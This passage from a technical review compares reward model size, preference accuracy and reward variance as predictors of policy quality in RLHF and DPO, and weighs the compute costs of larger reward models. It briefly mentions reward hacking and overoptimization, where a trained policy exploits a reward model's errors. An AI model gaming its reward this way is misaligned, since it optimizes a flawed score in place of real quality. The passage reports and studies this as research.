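Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the average gold rating of the five best stages was 1,467 for the 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 for the 8-billion and 1,630 for the 14-billion. Among reasoning judges, though, the 8-billion-parameter judge led the largest, but by only 51 points.

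The researchers summarized all 16 runs with a formula that makes the rating linear in the logarithms of policy size and judge size, with separate slopes for the two kinds of judge:

| Type of judge | Elo per doubling of the judge | Elo per doubling of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 136 | 176 |
| Reasoning | 116 | 119 |

The formula has six coefficients and an R² of 95.2%. Since every coefficient can differ between the two kinds of judge, it is effectively two separate fits, each with three coefficients and eight runs. Only five of the eight answer-only runs vary the size of the judge. The R² also includes variation explained by policy size and type of judge, so it is a poor measure of how straight the trend in judge size is. Between 4 and 14 billion parameters, the answer-only ratings above rise by about 90 Elo per doubling. This is less than the overall 136, which suggests that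 ratings rise faster per doubling among smaller judges.

The paper warns against treating these slopes as predictions or as a rule for dividing compute. It has only one training run per setting. The intervals in the table come from resampling the gold model's judgments, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. The same gold model also chose the best stages and rated them. The results also can't show that reasoning itself does harm, because one kind of judge was trained with supervised learning and the other with reinforcement learning.

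The gold model may be a bigger problem. It is an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share biases unrelated to writing quality with the answer-only judges. The researchers had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the two kinds of policy at their peaks. It chose the story from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%.

The paper calls this check inconclusive. It looks worse when set against the Elo gaps for the same two settings:

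| Judge size (4B policy) | Win rate implied by the Elo gap | Win rate with the second judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 69% | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 28.5% to 57.8% |
| 14B | 82% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 47.0% to 75.8% |

In both settings, the entire interval lies below the win rate that the gold model's ratings imply. A larger sample might still show an advantage under the second judge, but one smaller than those ratings imply. The second judge had different instructions and no people took part, so the comparison can't settle which policy writes better.

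Another reason for doubt is that when both judge and policy had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side's best stage began with the same line. A human reader who saw a few dozen of them would probably rate that policy lower than the gold model did.

The ratings also depended on tuning. In a separate set of runs, lowering β in the DPO loss from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so a poorly tuned training run could easily hide the benefit of a larger judge.

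### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

Accuracy counts mistakes without regard to their effect on training. In DPO, if a judge gets a pair the wrong way round, the gradient changes by

$$\beta\,\nabla\Delta,$$

so the harm depends on the size and direction of the push that this particular pair gives the policy. Suppose one judge makes scattered mistakes on 20% of pairs, and another makes 20% too but always in favour of stories with a dramatic opening line. The scattered mistakes largely cancel out. The systematic ones add up, and the policy learns to write dramatic openings.

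*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also points out that judges influence which pairs the policy learns from. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the training program discards the pair if the two verdicts contradict each other. The paper offers both mechanisms as possible explanations but measures neither.

Benchmarks also measure accuracy on the wrong responses. During training, a reward model has to score the policy's own responses, which change as the policy learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and pairs from the policy that the reward model would later train. Another large reward model, used as the gold standard, labeled all the pairs. The researchers made a sixth reward model by moving the gold scores closer together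 without changing their order.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% from the policy | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% from the policy | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% from the policy | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| No pairs from the policy | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
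| Squeezed gold scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Of the five trained reward models, the one that did best on UltraFeedback did worst on the policy's own responses. A benchmark made up of other models' responses would have ranked it first. Razin and colleagues report that reward models like this train policies poorly and tend to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors.

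The last column points to a different difficulty. Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the current policy is likely to write. A policy picks among responses according to adjustable internal scores. Raising the internal score of response $i$ by a small amount changes the average reward at the rate

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of the response, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. Take two equally likely responses. If their rewards differ by 1, the rate is 0.25 for the better one. If they differ by 0.02, it is 0.005, and learning starts fifty times more slowly, although both reward models rank the pair correctly.

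Multiplying every score by fifty would fix this toy case, but it would not help if the scores had an ordinary spread overall and varied only among responses the policy hardly ever writes. Razin and colleagues therefore put all scores on a common scale before measuring the variance. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the minimum time.

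The experiments used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. Training with the squeezed reward model, which never ranks a pair wrongly, raised the gold score much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models worked better than the gold scores, whose variance was only 0.256. That advantage does not last, because with a proxy the gold score levels off sooner and may then fall. Variance mainly affects how fast a policy improves, while accuracy mainly affects how far it can improve before overoptimization begins.

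Because variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, no single ranking of reward models can suit every policy. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, on several policies and found that the best reward model differed between policies. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance with every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own reward but no matching rise in the gold score.

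### How well accuracy predicts the result

The most systematic measurement comes from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench with how much of the possible gain in gold score the resulting policy achieved. The correlation was 0.752 for best-of-n sampling and 0.640 for PPO.

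These correlations are fairly strong, but accuracy explains only 57% of the variance in the first case and 41% in the second. Policies trained with similarly accurate reward models could still produce very different results. The 90 pairs also reuse the same ten models, so they amount to far fewer than 90 independent observations.

With best-of-n, a reward model's accuracy in mathematics was the best predictor of results in mathematics, with a rank correlation of 0.61. With PPO, that correlation fell to 0.15, and accuracy on safety questions predicted mathematics results better, at 0.31. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO training.

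They also expected test responses from the policy's own starting model to predict the policy's results better, but these didn't do so consistently. This seems at odds with Razin and colleagues, who found a large difference between the policy's own responses and others. The discrepancy may come from differences in the reward models, since flipping labels at random makes a model worse everywhere, whereas changing the source of the training pairs makes it better on some responses and worse on others.

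Razin and colleagues calculated correlations too, between properties of their six reward models and the rise in gold score after one epoch:

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in gold score |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.51 |
| Variance and both accuracies, averaged | 0.94 |

With six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so neither negative correlation is distinguishable from zero. The squeezed model, an artificial case, also strongly affects the result. The other five models rank in the same order by accuracy on the policy's own responses as by reward variance. The experiment shows that high accuracy is not enough, but not that this kind of accuracy is uninformative about ordinary reward models.

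Accuracy predicts results better in best-of-n sampling than in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n depends only on which response scores highest, so reward variance doesn't matter, and Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. This fits the higher correlation that Wen and colleagues found. In tests with 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues also found that RewardBench 2 scores strongly predicted best-of-n results. In reinforcement learning, they found that the outcome also depended on whether the policy and the reward model derived from the same language model.

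The other results use a gold model or an automatic test to judge the outcome, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* trained one language model with several different reward models and let visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the resulting policies. This is the experiment in which higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies among the top reward models. To find better predictors, the paper assembled 16,038 votes by 6,120 people, and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a program can check for correctness. These responses can reveal overoptimization without any training, since a reward model should pick better responses when it has more to choose from. On a set of programming problems, many reward models began to pick worse responses as the number grew.

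*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the mismatch between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap". It reports that its own benchmark predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

### Size and accuracy taken together

Larger reward models usually trained better policies when the training method stayed the same. This held for Gao and colleagues' proxies over a thousandfold range of sizes and for the answer-only judges over a 23-fold range, though not for the largest reasoning judge.

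Accuracy most clearly failed to predict policy quality in comparisons where something else also changed, such as the format of the verdict, the source of the training pairs or the spread of the scores. Where reward models differed only in label noise, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, accuracy predicted policy quality moderately well. A developer can therefore trust an accuracy gain from a larger model of the same kind more than an equal gain from a new training method. Even so, accuracy can mislead when little else changes. The last two of the reasoning judge's seven stages differed only by 50 steps of training, yet the policy got worse while accuracy rose by 3.1 points.

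That result would be impossible if a given gain in accuracy always produced the same gain in policy quality. Even with a law that predicted preference accuracy perfectly, we still wouldn't know how much the policy would improve, and we could even be wrong about whether it would get better or worse.

The evidence that larger reward models train better policies is also limited, because gold models rather than people measured the benefit. In both experiments that trained policies with reward models of many sizes, the gold model came from the same family as the proxies. A larger proxy may do better partly because it reproduces the gold model's quirks more closely, which people would not reward. Repeating the comparison of judge sizes with human readers would show how much of the 136 Elo per doubling remains.

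## Choosing the size of a reward model

A larger reward model is worth the money if it improves the policy more than spending the same amount on preference labels, a larger policy or extra samples at each use. A scaling law for the reward model's loss predicts neither the policy's improvement nor the cost. The cost is easier to estimate.

### What scoring costs

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates each response, at about 2 operations per parameter per token, and then learns from it, at about 6, which comes to about 8 in all. The reward model only reads the response, at a cost of 2. With $P$ parameters in the policy and $R$ in the reward model, scoring takes up this share of the total:

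$$\frac{2R}{8P+2R} = \frac{R}{4P+R}$$

A reward model as large as the policy takes 20% of the total, and one four times as large takes 50%. Doubling the reward model increases the total by the reward model's current share, because it adds the same amount again. For a reward model a tenth the size of the policy, that increase is only 2.4%.

The formula leaves out two other models that PPO usually needs. One is a frozen copy of the starting policy, which serves as the reference for the KL penalty and costs another $2P$. The other is the value model, which predicts the reward from an unfinished response and trains alongside the policy at about 8 operations per parameter. Developers often start the value model from the reward model, so the two have the same size. The total is then $10P + 10R$:

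| Reward model size, relative to the policy | Share for scoring, simple formula | Share for reward and value models, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2% | 9% |
| Equal | 20% | 50% |
| Four times | 50% | 80% |
| Ten times | 71% | 91% |

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives an idea of how much time and memory the value model takes in practice. Its method stops updating the value model and uses that model's predictions to calculate the reward. This cut the time per training step by 28%, from 582 to 421 seconds, and saved 9.4 GB of memory per processor. The arithmetic above predicts a saving of about a third if the value model was as large as the policy.

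The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of the hardware and time needed. Every model has to fit in memory, even while idle. Generation keeps processors less busy than scoring because it produces one token at a time, so scoring usually takes a smaller share of the time than of the operations. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, $R$ should count only the active ones, although all of them have to fit in memory.

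Some reward models read more than the response. POLAR also reads a reference answer, which roughly doubles the compute. The judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* read each pair of stories in both orders, so scoring took about 4 operations per parameter for each token the policy wrote. A reasoning judge that also wrote 1,000 tokens each time it read a pair of 1,000-token stories would need about 6 operations, and would have to generate its tokens one at a time.

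Under a fixed compute budget, using more compute to score responses leaves less for training the policy. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) found that with rule-based rewards, nearly all the compute went to generating responses and updating the policy, while a reward model that scores reasoning steps used a noticeable share.

### What POLAR's larger model bought

POLAR is a rare case in which both the cost of a larger reward model and its effect on policies are public. Dou and colleagues ran the first stage of POLAR-1.8B on 320 processors for 57 hours, which is 18,240 GPU-hours. For POLAR-7B they used 912 processors for 175 hours, or 159,600 GPU-hours. They then trained four policies with each reward model and averaged the scores on 20 benchmarks:

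| Policy | Before training | With POLAR-1.8B | With POLAR-7B | Gain from the larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3, 8B | 56.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 47.36 | 52.71 | 56.33 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 54.95 | 60.35 | 60.90 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 64.49 | 68.55 | 70.47 | 1.92 |

The extra 141,360 GPU-hours raised scores by an average of 1.7 points. The smaller model achieved three-quarters of the improvement with about a ninth of the processor time. On Llama, most of the extra gain came from the general-task category, where the score rose from 28.0 to 37.0, while coding, mathematics and knowledge each rose by about a point or less. Dou and colleagues averaged over several random seeds but did not publish the spread, so the two smallest gains may be noise.

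These gains can't all be credited to size. POLAR-7B trained on nearly four times as much first-stage data, and the language model it started from had read 4 trillion tokens, against 2.5 trillion for the smaller one. The versions that skip the first stage are a cleaner test, because both sizes learned from the same 150,000 ranked examples. Dou and colleagues used them to train only the InternLM policy:

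| Version of the reward model | 1.8B | 7B | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 57.60 | 59.73 | 2.13 |
| With reference answers | 59.45 | 60.76 | 1.31 |
| With reference answers and first stage (POLAR) | 62.60 | 63.18 | 0.58 |

For an ordinary reward model, the larger size was well worth the extra compute. Training on the ranked examples took about 8 GPU-hours at 7 billion parameters and 4 at 1.8 billion, and the underlying language models were already public. POLAR's first training stage added 3.2 points at the smaller size and took 18,240 GPU-hours. Moving up to POLAR-7B took nearly eight times that many additional GPU-hours and added 0.6 points on this policy.

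Preference accuracy would have shown almost none of this. The two POLAR models had similar accuracy. At 7 billion parameters, the first stage did not raise accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have skipped that stage, even though the policy trained with it scored 2.4 points higher.

The GPU-hours also exclude the compute used to generate the training text. The 131 base models in the pool average about 12 billion parameters. If all of them contributed equally, generating 3.6 trillion tokens took around $9\times10^{22}$ operations, more than half as many as training POLAR-7B on those tokens.

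One reward model can train many policies, which counts in POLAR's favour. A PPO run on a policy with 7 or 8 billion parameters took about 1,536 GPU-hours, so the extra compute for POLAR-7B equalled 92 such runs. Spread over 100 policies, it would still nearly double the compute needed for each.

### What else the money could buy

In the summary experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, doubling the size of the reward model improved accuracy about as much as tripling the number of labels. Suppose, for illustration, that a comparison costs \$1 and a GPU-hour \$2. Tripling a set of 60,000 comparisons then costs \$120,000. Doubling a reward model that is as large as the policy adds 20% to 50% to a run of 1,536 GPU-hours, or about \$600 to \$1,500. At these prices, doubling the model is far cheaper than tripling the labels, as long as a suitable larger language model already exists. It is no longer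 cheaper if the model needs a POLAR-style first stage, whose extra 141,360 GPU-hours would cost about \$283,000, enough to nearly double the 150,000 ranked examples even at \$2 each.

More labels also bring diminishing returns. Under the curves in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would add only 9% to 11% of the gain from increasing it from 600 to 300,000. On the other hand, the paper's theoretical ceiling on the policy's improvement applies however the reward model is fitted to the comparisons. If the theory were literally true, a larger reward model could approach the ceiling but never raise it. But the theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other, so a label on one answer carries no information about a similar one. Real reward models start with much knowledge from their original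 training, and larger ones probably start with more.

**Policy size.** *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* includes a fairly direct comparison. Counting the reference policy and the judge's two readings, a run costs about $10P + 4R$, which gives these totals for runs with answer-only judges:

| Policy | Judge | Relative compute | Average gold rating of the five best stages |
|---|---|---|---|
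| 4B | 4B | 56 | 1,467 |
| 4B | 8B | 72 | 1,513 |
| 4B | 14B | 96 | 1,630 |
| 8B | 4B | 96 | 1,645 |

For the same training compute, the larger judge and the larger policy led to almost the same gold rating. But the larger policy, with 8 billion parameters, takes twice as much compute as the smaller one every time someone uses it, whereas the judge takes none after training. That favours the larger judge for a widely used model, provided that the gold ratings reflect real quality, which is doubtful here.

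With reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter judge and a 4-billion-parameter policy did better than the reverse, scoring 1,488 compared with 1,402, but each setting was run only once.

A developer can use best-of-n sampling instead of training the policy. With 16 answers and a reward model as large as the policy, each token that reaches the user takes 32 times as much compute as ordinary generation. Reinforcement learning takes more compute at the start but adds none per answer. By the simple formula, sampling uses more compute in total once users have received about a sixth as many tokens as the policy would have trained on.

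Whether training on the reward or selecting among samples gives better answers seems to depend on the policy. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compared the two on four sets of medical questions, with 16 samples per question and a reward model that scores reasoning steps. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, training gave an average accuracy of 73.4%, against 68.5% for the best selection method. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, selection was more accurate, at 63.3% against 61.4%. According to the paper, this is because selection needs only one good answer among the 16, while training needs a policy that can learn to produce good answers regularly.

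Reward model size still matters for sampling. In *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter reward model consistently guided a search through mathematical reasoning better than a 7-billion-parameter one, though the smaller model clearly beat a majority vote among answers.

### Choices that developers have explained

The best-known explanation for a choice of reward model size is in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. They thought a 175-billion-parameter reward model might reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model, and it would have greatly increased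 the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to "equally strong PPO models".

Saving compute is a much stronger reason to use a small reward model with the small policies than with the large one. By the PPO formula above, reward and value models with 175 billion parameters would have multiplied the compute by about 24 for the smallest policy but only by 1.9 for the largest. The final InstructGPT models also trained on eight ordinary pretraining examples for every response they generated, which would have made the relative increase even smaller.

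Ouyang and colleagues gave no figures for the preliminary experiments, so it is hard to know how large a difference they could have missed. Their reward models probably had room to improve. The models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy. Those labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which would put the ceiling on a model's accuracy at about 84% if labellers err independently and at the same rate on every comparison. The instability may also matter less now, because developers have since trained usable reward models with 70 billion parameters or more.

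*DRT* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, varied only the size of its Qwen3 reward model. Every reward model with 14 billion parameters or more led to results within one point of those from the 235-billion-parameter model, and only the 8-billion-parameter model fell further behind. Larger reward models generally led to shorter reasoning, however. A smaller model may be enough when scoring is easier, since these reward models had reference steps to compare with, and POLAR's references also reduced the benefit of size.

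Two robotics projects made opposite choices. *WoVR* (2026) compared a small image classifier that detects whether the robot has succeeded with a 2-billion-parameter model that scores its progress, so the two differed in the kind of reward as well as in size. The larger model sped up early learning, but final performance was similar with both. It also made data collection about three times slower, so the researchers chose the small one. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), larger reward models worked better, and the researchers used one with 72 billion parameters for real-world tasks. Voting among several of its outputs improved reliability further but took more time and GPU-hours.

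### A pilot study

Because the results are so mixed, a developer has good reason to run a pilot before paying for a large reward model. The pilot should include reward models across at least a hundredfold range of sizes, with several seeds at each size and a learning rate tuned for each. If accuracy varies by one point between seeds, the estimated gain per doubling of model size would typically be accurate to within 0.9 points with five models over a twentyfold range and one seed each. With five sizes over a hundredfold range and three seeds each, it would be accurate to within 0.24 points.

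Finding suitable starting models may be difficult. The ordinary Qwen3 models, for example, run from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, only a 53-fold range. Adding models from another family would widen the range but mix the effect of size with that of the original training, so a narrower range within one family is probably better.

The developer should leave the largest reward model out of the fit. Before training that model, the developer should record its predicted performance, with prediction intervals, under a straight line, a curve with a floor and a curve with a changing slope. If the predictions are too close for the run to distinguish between them, the held-out model is too close in size to the fitted models to be a useful test.

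Finally, the pilot needs to include policy training, because accuracy alone would have been misleading in POLAR's case. Training with three sizes of reward model and two seeds for each would take six policy runs. The developer should use the policy it plans to release, or a smaller relative of it, since POLAR's gains varied more than sixfold between policies. People, or at least a judge from a different model family, should compare the finished policies without knowing which is which. About 400 comparisons would measure a win rate to within 5 points either way. The developer should also save policies throughout training, to avoid mistaking overoptimization in one run for a weak reward model.

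The policy runs make up nearly all of the cost. The estimates below assume 100,000 comparisons with 1,000 tokens each, the processor efficiency of the POLAR-7B run, and policy runs as long as POLAR's:

| Part of the pilot | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Five reward models, 70 million to 7 billion parameters, three seeds | 15 | about 20 |
| Trials of five learning rates at each size | 25 | about 30 |
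| Held-out reward model, 70 billion parameters | 1 | about 45 |
| Policies with 8 billion parameters | 6 | about 9,200 |

Real reward model runs would be less efficient than this, especially the smallest ones, but the proportions are realistic. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) used 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. Its policy runs took about 2,950 GPU-hours, while training the reward models, sampling and scoring together took fewer than 100. Shortening the policy runs would save the most compute. In *Unlocking the Critic*, 300 training steps took 264 to 388 GPU-hours.

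### How much weight to give five points

Sometimes a developer has only a published fit to go on. The table below takes POLAR's size law as an example and adds the curve with a floor of 0.33, which matches the law at both ends of the fitted range. The last two columns show how much of the forecast improvement a developer should plan on. **These shares are a judgement, not the result of a calculation.**

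| Step beyond the largest fitted model | Fall in loss, published law | Fall in loss, floor of 0.33 | Share of the forecast to plan on | Planned fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.9% | 1.9% | three-quarters | 2.2% |
| 10 times | 9.3% | 5.2% | half | 4.7% |
| 100 times | 17.8% | 8.0% | three-tenths | 5.3% |

At twice the size of the fitted models, the rival curves still give nearly the same predictions, and the same training settings will probably still work. At ten times, a floor could remove almost half of the forecast improvement, and poorly chosen settings could remove more. At a hundred times, the planned improvement is hardly larger than at ten times, so the fit gives almost no reason to prefer the larger model. If a held-out model ten times larger than the fitted ones matched its forecast, it would be reasonable to plan on three-quarters of the forecast improvement at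 ten times the size and half at a hundred times.

These shares apply only to loss on data like that used for the fit. Dou and colleagues did not measure preference accuracy or policy quality for the five models, so the fit deserves very little weight in predicting either, however short the extrapolation.

### When large runs are too expensive to repeat

The small training runs are worth repeating with new seeds even in a large project, where nobody is likely to repeat a final run that occupies 912 GPUs for a week. If POLAR's five fitted models were evenly spaced in size and each trained on 54 billion tokens, the whole sweep took about $6\times10^{20}$ operations, or around 630 GPU-hours at the efficiency of the POLAR-7B run. Two more sweeps with new seeds would have added less than 1% to the GPU-hours used for POLAR-7B, or about 2.4% if small models use GPUs only a third as efficiently.

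A single large run can contradict a forecast that the developer recorded beforehand, and this test requires no training beyond the run already planned. Most reward models also have no compute-intensive first stage. Training even a 70-billion-parameter model of this kind on 100,000 comparisons takes tens or perhaps hundreds of GPU-hours, so the developer can repeat the large run with several seeds.

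Small repeated runs can't reveal problems that appear only in large models. Ouyang and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter reward models were unstable, although their 6-billion-parameter ones were not, and Wang and colleagues saw a sudden drop in loss in their largest model. A developer can limit this risk by increasing the size about tenfold at a time, and by checking each model against its forecast and in a short policy run before training the next.
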